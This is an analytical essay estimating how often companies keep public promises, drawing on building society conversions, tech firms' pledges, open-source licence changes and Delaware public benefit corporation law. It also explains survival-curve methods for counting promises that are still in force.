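People remember the famous betrayals, so a count based on well-known cases can overstate how often companies break their promises. In June 2008, a columnist in The Independent described the disasters among building societies that had converted to banks and wrote that only Nationwide and "a few tiddlers" remained of the old industry, although there were more than 50 other societies. Shiwakoti and colleagues pointed out that earlier academic research had also focused on Northern Rock and other prominent failures instead of studying all ten converted societies. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 of 100 companies broke a promise, and journalists wrote about 80% of those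 companies but only 20% of the ones that kept theirs. A researcher working from press articles would find 24 companies that broke a promise and 14 that kept theirs, and would report a rate of 63% instead of 30%.

A list on which every company has a good story is a sign of this distortion. For each company, the forecaster should ask whether she would have heard of it if nothing had gone wrong. If the answer is usually no, she should discard the list and start from one drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as a stock exchange's new listings for a given year.

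Counting only the companies that exist today leaves out the ones that failed. All of today's building societies are mutual, so starting from them gives a persistence rate of 100%, while starting from the ten that gave up mutual status gives a rate of zero. The same effect can creep into careful work. Casu's *An Analysis of the Relative Performance of UK Banks and Building Societies* (2015), written for the Building Societies Association, found that societies were further from insolvency than banks throughout 2000 to 2014, and that the differences between societies shrank after the crisis. Casu noted that the differences shrank mainly because the societies with extreme scores merged, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that the average society became steadier.

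Leaving out technology companies that have closed could make the rate too high or too low. The social network Ello closed without a known breach of its advertising ban, so omitting it would lower the rate. Another closed company might have sold its users' data in its last month, and omitting that one would hide a broken promise. A list with no closed companies probably has this problem, since many start-ups close within a few years.

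Old companies have had more time to adopt protective structures. After 1997, many of the remaining building societies required new members to sign any future windfall over to charity, which removed the carpetbaggers' motive. Almost all the societies with this rule stayed mutual, and most of those that converted lacked it. But only societies that were still mutual in the late 1990s could adopt the rule.

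Counting the years before a company adopted a protection as protected years can make a useless protection look very effective. Suppose 100 companies each have a 5% chance a year of breaking their promise, and every company that keeps its promise for 15 years then adopts a special share that does nothing. The protected group will contain about 46 companies that all kept their promise for at least 15 years, and the unprotected group will contain about 54 that all broke it sooner, even though the share had no effect. To avoid this error, the years between a company's promise and its adoption of a protection should count as unprotected, and only the years after adoption should count as protected. The adoption dates of Denmark's foundation-owned companies, some of them very old, need the same check.

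A list full of recent pledges will make companies look faithful, because a pledge made last year has not yet been tested and is almost certain to be intact. In the summer of 2007, three of the six former building societies that had listed on the stock exchange were still independent. Northern Rock looked like a success, and a parliamentary inquiry had heard that it had performed strongly since converting, according to MPA. Shiwakoti, Keasey and Hudson (2008) studied the four large societies that floated in 1997, and their results cast doubt on the idea that mutuals generally do better than banks. Batiz-Lazo and Billings (2009), in *Comparative performance of UK mutual building societies and stock retail banks*, replied that all four had since changed owners, so the good performance had either faded or been "perhaps illusory". They did not dispute the four-year figures but questioned whether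 four years was long enough.

### Counting promises that are still in force

A promise still unbroken at the time of counting is a censored case. Its final outcome is unknown, but a promise intact after ten years is evidence that promises can last that long. Leaving such cases out discards this evidence, and counting them as permanently kept assumes an outcome that nobody has observed. A survival curve avoids both errors by counting each promise only for the period in which it was observed.

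In a hypothetical example, a researcher tracks six promises. Companies broke three of them, after 2, 4 and 8 years. The other three were still intact when she last checked, at 5, 10 and 12 years. For each break, she calculates what share of the promises still under observation survived it. She then multiplies the three shares together.

| Year of break | Promises under observation | Share that survived | Kept so far |
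|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 4 | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 8 | 3 | 2/3 | 44% |

Only three promises were under observation at year 8, because two had already broken and the researcher had stopped watching another at year 5. The curve therefore ends at

5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 44%.

The naive rate is three intact promises out of six, or 50%. This is too high because the five-year-old promise is counted as intact at year 8, which it has not yet reached. Dropping that promise leaves two intact out of five, or 40%, which is too low because it ignores the five years when the promise held. Statisticians call the curve the Kaplan–Meier estimate, and it gives no information beyond year 12, when the last observation ends.

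With only six cases, the curve is also very uncertain. The usual formula gives a standard error, the typical error from chance alone, of 22 percentage points. The method also assumes that promises drop out of the data for reasons unrelated to their chances of being kept, which is often untrue. A company may close or merge because its position had become hopeless, as several building societies did in 2008. Trying both extremes shows how much this matters. The curve would end at 33% if the five-year-old promise had been broken the day after the last check, and at 50% if it had lasted beyond year 8. The forecaster can publish that range, but if it is too wide to be useful, she should find out what happened to the company.

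### Yearly rates and longer forecasts

A hazard rate is the chance per year that a promise still in force is broken. The simplest estimate divides the number of broken promises by the total number of years over which all the promises were observed. The six invented promises were observed for 2 + 4 + 5 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 41 years in total, and three were broken, so the estimated hazard rate is 3 ÷ 41, or 7.3% a year.

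To turn a yearly rate h into the chance of a break within t years, the forecaster multiplies the yearly chances of survival and subtracts the result from 1:

chance of a break within t years = 1 − (1 − h)^t.

At 7.3% a year, the chance of a break within ten years is 1 − 0.927¹⁰, or 53%. Multiplying 7.3% by ten would give 73%, which is wrong because a promise can be broken only once and the later years apply only to promises that are still alive. To go the other way, from a chance P over t years to a yearly rate, the formula is

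h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/t).

If 70% of companies drop a promise within ten years, the hazard rate is 1 − 0.3^(1/10), or 11.3% a year, and not 7%.

The formulas are exact only if the yearly risk stays the same. At 7.3% a year, 40% of promises should survive 12 years. The survival curve shows 44%, which is close enough for six cases. Real risks usually change over time. By the end of June 2007, the six former societies on the stock exchange had spent a total of about 49 years as independent banks, and three had lost their independence, a rate of 6% a year. By October 2008, the total was about 53 years and all six had lost their independence, a rate of 11% a year, nearly double the estimate from sixteen months earlier.

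The yearly risk that a society would convert changed even more. The totals in the table are in "society-years", the sum of the number of societies in existence at the start of each year. The figures for 1989 and 1990 are interpolated.

| Period | Society-years | Conversions | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | about 850 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1995–2000 | 450 | 9 | 2.0% |
| 2001–2024 | about 1,230 | 1 | 0.1% |

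The one case after 2000 is Kent Reliance's transfer in 2011, which some researchers do not count as a conversion. Leaving it out would make the last rate zero.

Ten societies converted in the 14 years to 2000. Over about 1,300 society-years, that is a rate of 0.8% a year, or a 10% chance of converting over the whole period. The share of societies that converted was lower, at 7%, because many merged early and never had 14 years in which to convert. But the rate varied widely over time. Someone forecasting at the end of 1994 from eight years of data would have expected fewer than one conversion in the next six years, and there were nine. Someone extrapolating from the late 1990s would have expected about 25 conversions between 2001 and 2024.

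The law allowed conversion throughout, so it does not explain the wave by itself. Members had seen what Abbey National's customers received, the large societies were attractive targets, and each payout encouraged people to open accounts elsewhere. Afterwards, the biggest candidates had gone and the charity rule had removed much of the reward. An average rate is therefore safest for a long period that includes both quiet years and a wave. A shorter forecast needs separate rates for years with and without a pressure event, and an estimate of how many of each the company is likely to face.

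## What happened to tech companies' public promises

Nobody keeps a register of technology companies' promises as the Building Societies Association does for its members, so a forecaster has to build her own list. The rule for the list below has three tests:

- The promise ruled out some specific conduct, so an outsider could check it.
- The company, or a founder speaking for it, made the promise publicly no later than the event that tested it.
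- The company went through a sale, a stock market listing or a venture funding round, or grew to revenue of more than $100 million a year.

Giving open-source software to a neutral nonprofit foundation also counts as a promise. The software's licence lets anyone use, change and resell it. The company usually hands over the project's name as well, and can no longer change the licence on its own.

The rule excludes some well-known organizations. Craigslist limited its charges as a business practice, but there is no dated wording to check. Signal, a messaging service owned by a nonprofit, carries no advertising but has faced none of the events in the third test. Mozilla deleted its promise never to sell personal data, but no single event forced it to do so.

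| Promise | Made | What tested it | Strict coder | Lenient coder | Years held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: "free and always will be" | Dec 2008 | Listing, 2012 | Abandoned | Diluted | 10.7 |
| WhatsApp: no advertising | Jun 2012 | Sale to Facebook, 2014 | Abandoned | Diluted | 13.0 |
| Oculus: no compulsory Facebook login | Mar 2014 | Sale to Facebook, 2014 | Abandoned | Diluted | 6.5 |
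| Couchsurfing: no charge to host or stay | Aug 2011 | Venture funding, 2011 | Abandoned | Abandoned | 8.7 |
| Google: no payment for search results | Apr 2004 | Listing, 2004 | Abandoned | Kept | 8.5 |
| Elastic: no change to its open licence | Apr 2018 | Listing, 2018 | Abandoned | Diluted | 2.8 |
| Redis: core software stays under its open licence | Aug 2018 | Venture funding, 2019–21 | Abandoned | Diluted | 5.6 |
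| Ello: no paid advertising | Oct 2014 | Venture funding, 2014 | Kept, closed | Kept, closed | about 9 |
| Wikipedia: no advertising | Aug 2002 | Rising costs | Kept | Kept | 24.3 |
| LinkedIn: gave Kafka to a foundation | 2011 | Sale to Microsoft, 2016 | Kept | Kept | about 15 |
| Synadia: gave NATS to a foundation | 2018 | Its own attempt to withdraw, 2025 | Kept | Kept | 8.2 |
| Buoyant: gave Linkerd to a foundation | 2017 | Need for revenue, 2024 | Diluted | Kept | 7.1 |
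| Databricks: gave Delta Lake to a foundation | 2019 | Rapid growth | Kept | Kept | 6.6 |
| Zilliz: gave Milvus to a foundation | 2020 | Venture funding | Kept | Kept | 6.1 |

For broken promises, the last column counts years up to the date the strict coder assigned. The five foundation projects are infrastructure software that other companies build on. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026), a catalogue of 105 open-source projects, is the source for their outcomes. It ends in May 2026, so their years are counted only up to then.

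Google's row is the most debatable. From October 2012, American merchants had to pay to appear in Google's shopping results. The strict coder counts that as taking payment for search results. The lenient coder treats the shopping listings as labelled advertising, shown beside ordinary results that nobody could buy.

Wikipedia's promise not to sell advertisements has lasted the longest of any on the list. In 2002 the site still belonged to Bomis, a for-profit company run by Jimmy Wales, and some contributors feared that it would start running ads. Wales announced that it never would. The next year he transferred the site to a new nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation, so no later owner of Bomis could reverse his decision.

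### Couchsurfing, Oculus and Facebook

Couchsurfing is a website where travellers find people who will host them for free. *The Commodification of the Couch*, an academic paper, reports that volunteers did much of the work of building the site, expecting it to become an official nonprofit. Couchsurfing took in nearly $2 million in 2010, mostly in donations from members, but its expenses had begun to exceed its revenue and its reserves were slim, The Magazine reported. In August 2011 its founder, Casey Fenton, turned it into a for-profit company and raised $7.6 million from venture investors. The old organisation's assets, which came to almost $1 million according to Nonprofit Quarterly, had to go to charity.

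Fenton assured members that the mission would stay the same, and his announcement said that CouchSurfing "will never make you pay to host and surf". It also said that the company had become a B Corporation, with a score of 106.8 when 80 was enough to pass. Fenton had confused B Corporation certification, which is private, with benefit corporation status, a legal form that Delaware did not offer until 2013, according to Wikipedia's article on the company. Members who thought the announcement created a new legal duty for the directors were mistaken, and only the company's word backed the promise not to charge them.

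Couchsurfing eventually raised $22.6 million in total. *The Commodification of the Couch* argued that the free service did not change at that point, but that the company now owed its investors a return. In 2020, Couchsurfing introduced a compulsory fee and blamed the pandemic. One member told LX that the change was "basically a betrayal of its users". The company's explanation is plausible, since few people wanted to sleep in strangers' homes that spring. But nine years earlier Fenton had said "never", without an exception for hard times, and a coder records the fee as a breach whatever the reason. The volunteers' expectation that Couchsurfing would be a nonprofit should be a separate entry, recorded as broken in 2011, if someone can find the original wording and its date.

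Oculus, which makes virtual-reality headsets, made a narrower promise. In March 2014 Facebook announced that it would buy the company, for $2.3 billion according to Engadget's *The Oculus community hates Facebook’s login policy switch*, and many early Oculus supporters were furious. The same day, the founder, Palmer Luckey, guaranteed on Reddit that people would not have to sign in to Facebook "every time" they put the headset on, in an exchange preserved in Road to VR's *Here’s Where Facebook “Guaranteed” Users Would Never Need a Facebook Account*. UploadVR's *Palmer Luckey 'Really Believed' Oculus Wouldn't Ever Require Facebook Sign-In* reports that other Oculus executives gave similar assurances.

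From October 2020, Facebook required new Oculus users to sign in with a Facebook account. Existing users could keep their Oculus accounts until 1 January 2023, but risked losing some functions after that. Luckey, who had left in 2017, said he had "really believed" his assurances, which he based on promises made to him at the time. He was probably sincere, but that did not affect the 2020 decision.

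The better reason to mark Luckey's promise as diluted is that Meta, as Facebook had renamed itself, introduced separate Meta accounts in August 2022. Users no longer needed a profile on the social network, which gave them back part of what he had guaranteed, though they still needed an account with the parent company. Another argument for leniency is that Luckey's sentence, read literally, ruled out only logging in "every time", which a headset that stays logged in does not require. That reading is weak because he was answering someone who wanted to know whether Facebook would force its accounts on them.

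From December 2008, Facebook's login page told new users that the service was free and always would be. Around 7 August 2019 the company replaced this promise with "It's quick and easy", according to Gizmodo Australia. In *What we know about the small change to Facebook's slogan*, McCarthy (2019) wondered whether the new slogan signalled further changes. Users still paid nothing to join, so the lenient coder calls the promise diluted. The strict coder calls it abandoned, because the company deleted it and put nothing checkable in its place.

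The three promises each lasted more than six years after the funding, sale or listing that first tested them. Google's did too, as did WhatsApp's if it is counted as lasting until the first advertisements. Someone who checked a year or two after each deal would have found nearly all of these promises intact and might have concluded that fears about the deals were overblown.

### Twitter's sale to Elon Musk

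In May 2020, Twitter told employees that they could work from home permanently. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company on 27 October 2022 and ended remote work within two weeks.

*How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) examines what Twitter's leaders asked for when they sold the company. Elon Musk began buying shares in January 2022 and became the largest shareholder within six weeks, with 9.2%. The board adopted a poison pill to stop him from buying control without its agreement. Once he showed that he had the money, the directors negotiated, and they signed a deal on 25 April. Technology shares then fell by about 10% in ten weeks, and Musk tried to get out of the deal. Twitter sued to force him to complete the purchase, as the agreement entitled it to do. Just before the trial, he agreed to go ahead and paid the full price.

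The board therefore bargained hard, and shareholders received an average of 38% more than the company's market value before the deal. Shareholders other than Musk gained more than $10 billion in total. Executives and directors also did well. Bebchuk and his co-authors found that these leaders had secured nothing for employees, whom the company affectionately called "tweeps", or for the policies that Twitter had long advertised, such as those on hateful conduct and election integrity. The leaders had not even sought informal assurances from Musk, although his public statements gave them reason to expect changes.

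Defenders of Twitter's directors can point to Delaware's Revlon rule, which requires directors who have decided to sell a company to get the best price for shareholders. Bebchuk and colleagues answered that the rule did not bind the board until it signed the deal. Before then, the board could have kept the poison pill in place and refused any deal without better severance pay, and no rival bidder was waiting to offer the same price without that condition. Their argument is mostly convincing, but they also thought the board could have refused a deal to protect the company's culture. In the craigslist case, a Delaware judge had struck down a poison pill that directors defended on much the same ground, so Twitter's directors would have been safer saying the price was too low.

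One sale proves little, but two earlier studies by overlapping teams also found that corporate leaders generally disregarded the interests of people other than shareholders when they negotiated sales. One study covered more than 100 public companies bought between 2000 and 2019, all governed by state laws on those interests. The other covered more than 120 companies bought in the first two years of the Covid pandemic.

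Bebchuk and colleagues concluded that statements of mission and purpose are "mostly for show", which goes further than their evidence. The studies looked at what leaders negotiated, but a buyer can keep a promise that isn't in the contract, as Facebook kept WhatsApp's for some years. Board Agenda (2023), a corporate governance magazine, reported that other experts thought the Twitter paper overstated what the sale meant for companies that try to serve more than their shareholders. National Law Review's *The Horror! The Horror!* (2023) pointed out that the three scholars did not accuse the directors of breaking any legal duty. This makes the finding more useful to a forecaster, because directors who follow the law and do their job well can still sell a company without protecting its mission.

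Twitter is not on the list of 14 because values like civic integrity are too general for a coder to check, and because it made its remote work promise to employees, not users.

### How many of the 14 promises survived

The strict coder finds that companies failed to keep 8 of the 14 promises (57%), and the lenient coder finds 6 (43%). The 95% intervals are very wide because there are so few cases, running from 33% to 79% for the strict count and from 21% to 67% for the lenient one. The coders disagree much more about how badly companies broke their promises, since the strict coder marks seven promises as abandoned and the lenient coder marks only Couchsurfing's.

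On the strict reading, about half of these promises lasted ten years. The promises were in force for about 132 years in total, and eight were broken, a rate of 6% a year. If that rate were constant, a promise would have a 46% chance of being broken within ten years. The survival curve, which does not assume a constant yearly risk, gives 51%.

The total depends heavily on the inclusion rule.

| List | Not kept, strict | Not kept, lenient |
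|---|---|---|
| All 14 promises | 8 of 14 (57%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Without the five projects given to foundations | 7 of 9 (78%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| With Mozilla's promise and Twitter's to its staff added | 10 of 16 (63%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |

How the cases were found is a bigger problem than the rule. The broken promises of Facebook, Oculus, Couchsurfing, Elastic and Redis are easy to find because journalists and angry users wrote about them. If a broken promise were four times as likely as a kept one to reach the list, a fair sample would have two broken promises for every six kept, and the true rate of broken promises under the strict rule would be 25%. The kept promises have the opposite problem. Most are on the list because someone went looking for projects in foundations, so the table cannot show that foundations protect promises.

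### Why software companies close their open-source code

Open-source software allows a much better count, because many companies have faced the same decision and the licence file records what they did. Typically, a company gives away a useful program and sells hosting, support or extra features. If the program becomes popular, large cloud companies such as Amazon also earn money from it by offering it as a paid service. The original company can then publish new versions under a "source-available" licence, which lets people read the code but restricts some uses, usually those that compete with the company.

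Four companies made the best-known changes.

| Company | Listed | Restricted its licence | Lasting outside copy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Oct 2017 | Oct 2018 | None | Still restricted |
| Elastic | Oct 2018 | Early 2021 | OpenSearch | Added an open licence, Aug 2024 |
| HashiCorp | Dec 2021 | Aug 2023 | OpenTofu, OpenBao | Bought by IBM, Feb 2025; still restricted |
| Redis | Private | Mar 2024 | Valkey | Added an open licence, May 2025 |

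MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp each restricted their licences between one and two and a half years after listing on the stock market. That fits the idea that new shareholders bring pressure, but these three companies were chosen because they changed their licences, so they cannot show how often a listing leads to a change. Confluent, which sells services around the data-streaming program Kafka, restricted some of its software in December 2018, before listing in June 2021.

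Elastic and Redis had made explicit promises. In April 2018 Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, wrote that it had not changed the licence of its open code, "and we never will". In January 2021 it announced, under the title *Doubling down on open, Part II*, that it was changing that licence. AWS, Amazon's cloud business and the rival Elastic was trying to fend off, responded that month by quoting the 2018 promise.

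Redis makes a program that keeps data in a computer's memory so that other software can reach it quickly. In August 2018 the company put a more restrictive licence on some add-ons, and rumours spread that Redis itself was no longer open. The program's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), replied that it "is, and will remain, BSD licensed", referring to one of the simplest open licences. Redis (2018) also told users that the core program "will always remain BSD". The company changed the add-ons' terms again in 2019 and 2022 but left the core alone, according to the law firm Goodwin (2024). On 20 March 2024 it dropped the BSD licence from the core too. By then the program was fifteen years old and had more than 700 contributors, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Redis Adopts Dual Source-Available Licensing* (2024).

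The company's handling of its add-ons was a warning. It had already restricted everything it could without breaking its promise, and each time it said it was doing so because cloud companies profited from its work.

### Who has the power to change a licence

A company that wrote all of a program's code holds the copyright, so it can publish the next version under any licence it likes. Outsiders who contribute code own the copyright in their parts, so many companies ask them to sign a contributor licence agreement, which lets the company publish their work under other terms. DeVault (2021), in *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic*, complained that Elasticsearch's 1,573 contributors had kept their copyright but had given Elastic a licence to distribute their work without restriction. He believed that Elastic had planned to use this loophole from the start, though that is a guess about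 motive. Dmitrenko attributes each licence change in his catalogue to a single company with this kind of control.

Such agreements matter most when the old licence is "copyleft", as MongoDB's was, which means that anyone who distributes a changed version must keep it open. Permissive licences such as Apache and BSD already let anyone build a restricted product from the code. But rivals cannot copy the name, which is a trademark. If a company owns the name Redis, people looking for Redis find its restricted version, and anyone who wants to continue the open version has to start again under another name.

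Foundations usually take over the trademark from the company and tend to leave the copyright spread among the contributors. A nonprofit also cannot normally adopt a licence whose purpose is to enrich one business. Dolan (2023) wrote in *How open source foundations protect the licensing integrity of open source projects* that no project in a community-focused foundation had ever moved to a source-available licence. Dolan is an executive at the Linux Foundation, which hosts hundreds of such projects and has an interest in making this claim. Dmitrenko independently found no such change among 43 foundation projects over eight years, though this result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% over that period.

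Kafka is the clearest comparison because one company, under the same commercial pressure, restricted the software it controlled and left Kafka open. LinkedIn gave Kafka to the Apache Software Foundation in 2011, and some of Kafka's creators later founded Confluent. When Confluent restricted its licences in 2018, it could do so only for the surrounding tools it owned.

The promise to keep NATS open came closer to being broken. NATS is a program that passes messages between other programs. In April 2025 Synadia, the company behind it, tried to take it back from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which is part of the Linux Foundation, and move it to a restrictive licence. The CNCF's charter gives the Linux Foundation the trademark of any donated project, but Synadia had never transferred the registrations for NATS. After several weeks the two sides agreed that Synadia would assign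 the trademark to the Linux Foundation and NATS would stay open, while Synadia kept the right to sell a separate product under a restrictive licence. NATS therefore counts as a kept promise, although Synadia had tried to break it.

A foundation can keep a project's code open without controlling its releases, as happened with Linkerd, which manages traffic between programs. Buoyant employed all of Linkerd's core maintainers. In February 2024 the company stopped publishing free stable releases, the tested versions that companies install, and offered them only as part of a commercial product. Because the code stayed open, the foundation had no breach to object to. Users who had relied on the free releases had to pay for them or do the testing themselves.

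A company can also back down when no foundation is involved. In September 2017, the maintainer of Caddy, a web server owned by one company, began charging businesses for the official ready-to-run version. Users protested, and in 2019 he dropped the charge and began selling support instead. The reversal depended on his willingness to listen, which is harder to predict than who owns a trademark.

### What users did when the licence changed

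A company can restrict future versions of its software, but it cannot take back the open licence on versions that people already have. Anyone may copy the last open version and develop it separately, as what programmers call a fork. WhatsApp users had no such option when advertisements arrived, because they could not copy the service or bring their contacts along.

Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to non-open licences since 2018. She found that only three of those decisions, by Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis, led to lasting forks. She measured who did the work on the projects before and after each change.

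- **Elasticsearch.** Elastic's own employees wrote about 95% of the new code both before and after the change, so few contributors were left to leave. Amazon started the fork, OpenSearch, and its most active employees wrote 80% of the code added in the first year. By the year to September 2024 their share had fallen to 63%, and Amazon then gave the project to the Linux Foundation.
- **Terraform.** HashiCorp's program for managing cloud computers also had hardly any outside contributors. More than 100 companies signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse its decision. When it did not, some of them started OpenTofu. In the first year 31 people at 11 organisations did most of the work, and none of them had contributed to Terraform before.
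- **Redis.** In the year before the change, 12 regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the commits, or recorded changes to the code, and six Redis employees made 28%. In the six months after it, every one of those outsiders stopped contributing regularly. Many moved to Valkey, the fork that the Linux Foundation launched eight days after the change.

Redis added an open licence again in May 2025. By then Valkey, the Redis fork backed by Amazon and Google, had over 700 contributors, according to The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*. Redis's chief executive, Trollope (2025), wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the 2024 licence change had achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with its community. Elastic had returned to an open licence eight months earlier, three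 and a half years after dropping its original one.

Neither company went back to its original licence. Both added the AGPL, a copyleft licence that requires anyone who offers a changed version as an online service to publish the changes. When Redis moved its add-ons away from the AGPL in 2018, it said that the licence did not stop cloud companies from selling the software and that some large customers' policies forbade it. The promise that Redis would always remain BSD is therefore still broken, though its users are much better off than they were in 2024. A coder should record the return to open-source licensing in a separate, dated field, because overwriting the breach would erase the fact that users could not rely on the promise for more than a year.

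HashiCorp faced a lasting fork and did not return to an open-source license, so a fork does not guarantee a reversal. MongoDB had no lasting fork and did not return to one either. Four companies are too few to support much more than this.

It is also unclear what the companies gained. The analyst firm RedMonk (2024) studied the four with public accounts, MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, and found that revenue grew at about the same rate before and after the licence change. MongoDB's market value rose enormously and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable at the time. RedMonk, which disclosed that three of them were its clients, pointed out that nobody knows how they would have done with their old licences. Growth might have slowed without the change, so these figures don't show that it was pointless. But the managers broke their promises without clear evidence that they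 would gain from it, which is a reason to doubt that companies keep promises whenever they have nothing to gain by breaking them.

### The rate for open-source projects

Dmitrenko's sample of 105 projects can be used to calculate the share that became less open. He drew the projects mainly from a popularity ranking of databases, a foundation's list of projects and a practitioners' guide. He then looked for any event between January 2018 and May 2026 that left users with less open software, including licence changes, moving features into a paid product and dropping the open edition. He published no confidence intervals because he had not chosen the projects at random. The Wilson intervals in the table therefore account only for chance, not for how he selected the projects.

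| Group | Projects | With such an event | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 105 | 25 | 24% | 17% to 33% |
| All projects, licence changes only | 105 | 15 | 14% | 9% to 22% |
| Controlled by one company, venture-backed | 50 | 23 | 46% | 33% to 60% |
| In a foundation, without venture money behind it | 40 | 1 | 3% | 0% to 13% |
| In a foundation, led by one venture-backed company | 3 | 1 | 33% | 6% to 79% |

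The gap between 46% and 3% is too large to be chance. It does not depend on how a coder treats Linkerd, the most disputed case, because Linkerd is in the last row. The type of open licence made almost no difference. About 39% of single-company projects with permissive licences had an event, compared with about 40% of those with copyleft licences.

The overall rate is less certain. Dmitrenko added six projects by hand, and three of them (Linkerd and two AI memory tools, Mem0 and Zep) had events. Without the six, the rate is 22 of 99, or 22%. He may also have missed an event at the database company Couchbase, which Dolan lists as moving from the Apache licence to a restrictive one in March 2021. Counting it would make the total 26 of 105. Neither correction changes the rate much, but a bigger problem is that lists of popular software leave out projects that died quietly, and Dmitrenko suspects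 that volunteer and foundation projects are more likely to die that way.

Dmitrenko does not claim that foundations cause the difference. A company that expects to need a restrictive licence has a good reason to keep its project out of a foundation, and companies such as LinkedIn, which earned its money elsewhere, could afford to give a project away. The NATS dispute is better evidence of an effect than the percentages, because the company wanted to change the licence and the foundation's trademark claim helped stop it.

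The choice of which projects to count affects the rate much more than any of these corrections. The venture investor Tunguz listed six large companies built on open source, and five of them (83%) had moved to more restrictive terms. Only Databricks still used its original licence. All six had become big enough to be worth protecting from competitors. RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026) examined licences across the main public collections of software packages and found source-available ones too rare to measure. Most of those packages have no company behind them and nobody who would profit from a change.

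The 46% rate over about 8.4 years for venture-backed companies that control their own projects works out at 7% a year. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some of the projects started after 2018 and had less time to go wrong. The estimate from the 14 promises is 6% a year, but the two estimates are not independent, because Elastic and Redis appear in both.

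## What public benefit status and B Corp certification have achieved

Ello wrote its ban on advertising into its charter as a public benefit corporation (PBC), and Couchsurfing told its members that it had become a B Corporation. Both companies were about to bring in investors and hoped to reassure their users. Neither step gave an outsider the power to stop the company, which transferring a trademark to a foundation does. A PBC's protection comes from a few sections of state law. B Lab, a nonprofit that scores companies on their social and environmental record, awards the B Corp seal.

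### What Delaware requires of a PBC

Delaware introduced the PBC in August 2013, and its rules fit on two or three pages. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a company must name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. This means a positive effect on people or interests other than the stockholders, which can be artistic, environmental, medical, scientific or almost anything else. Allbirds, which made wool shoes, chose environmental conservation.

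The directors must then balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The law does not specify how much weight to give each. A director who is well informed and has no conflict of interest meets the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. For example, a board choosing between a factory that would earn $10 million a year and a cleaner one that would earn $9 million could lawfully build either.

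At least every two years, the company must also send its stockholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and its own assessment of it. The company doesn't have to publish this statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter requires it.

Only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance their interests with the public benefit. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The $2 million threshold applies at any listed company worth more than $100 million, so almost any investment fund could qualify at Anthropic, now a listed PBC. At a private start-up, the people with 2% are mostly founders and investors. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) points out that the intended beneficiaries cannot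 sue, so if a charter named a city's economic development as its benefit, the city could do nothing about a broken commitment. Even a stockholder who won might collect no damages, because neglecting a public benefit rarely costs stockholders money.

PBC law protects directors more than it constrains them. The craigslist ruling left directors of an ordinary company legally exposed if they openly put a mission ahead of profit, but a PBC's directors can cite their charter in defense. Their duty to balance profit with the mission also seems to let them accept a lower takeover bid from a buyer who would look after the mission, though it is unclear how far that freedom goes. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) listed the shortage of court decisions among the main drawbacks of the form.

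### How a shareholder vote can end the status

The balancing duty lasts only as long as the stockholders leave it in the charter. The share of votes needed to adopt or drop it has fallen over time. The percentages in the table are shares of all voting stock, including stock whose owners don't vote.

| Decision | Before the 2020 amendment | Since July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Become a PBC | 90% from 2013, two-thirds from 2015 | More than half |
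| Drop the status or change the stated benefit | Two-thirds | More than half |

The Delaware Code's old section, *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), also required a two-thirds vote for a merger into a company whose charter lacked the same public benefit. In July 2020 Delaware repealed these special rules to make it easier for companies to become PBCs, which also made it easier for them to stop being PBCs. Either change now needs only a board resolution and an ordinary majority vote, like any other charter amendment.

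Incomplete turnout widens the difference between the two rules. If holders of 75% of the shares vote, a two-thirds rule requires 89% of the votes cast, while a majority rule requires 67%. Under the old two-thirds rule, a modest group of committed shareholders could block a conversion.

Dammann warned that a buyer could exploit this by taking over a PBC, converting it into an ordinary company, and selling at a gain. This is the takeover in Hart and Zingales's model with an easy legal step added. The board's consent to the conversion is little obstacle, because the new owner can elect a new board.

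### What listed PBCs put in their charters

A company can close most of these gaps itself. Its charter can require a supermajority (more than an ordinary majority) to remove the public benefit, require the company to pay the legal costs of shareholders who sue to enforce it, or require public reports. Dammann tested whether companies do this by reading the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded on a stock exchange by the end of 2023, leaving out one shell company that had no business yet. He found financial data for 17 of them and matched each with 20 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been listed for as long, for a comparison group of 340.

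Only four of the 19 charters required a supermajority to drop PBC status or change the benefit. Thirteen of the other 15 required one to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew about this protection but did not apply it to the mission. None of the 19 made it easier for shareholders to sue. On a five-point index of provisions that shield directors from lawsuits, PBCs averaged 2.53 and ordinary companies 2.50. On a six-point index of provisions that insulate the board from shareholders, PBCs averaged 5.06 and ordinary companies 5.00.

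Nine of the 19 PBCs had shares with unequal voting rights. Dammann also reported that PBCs used such shares somewhat more often than ordinary companies, but that comparison is unreliable because his table puts the PBC figure at 94%, which is inconsistent with nine of 19.

He was fairly hopeful overall. He counted 16 of the 19 (84%) as using a supermajority rule, unequal votes or B Lab certification, and thought this eased the fear that companies adopt the form only for show. But the three measures differ a great deal in strength. A company can let its certification lapse, and excluding it leaves 11 of the 19 (58%). Unequal votes protect a mission only while the founders care about it, and excluding those as well leaves four (21%).

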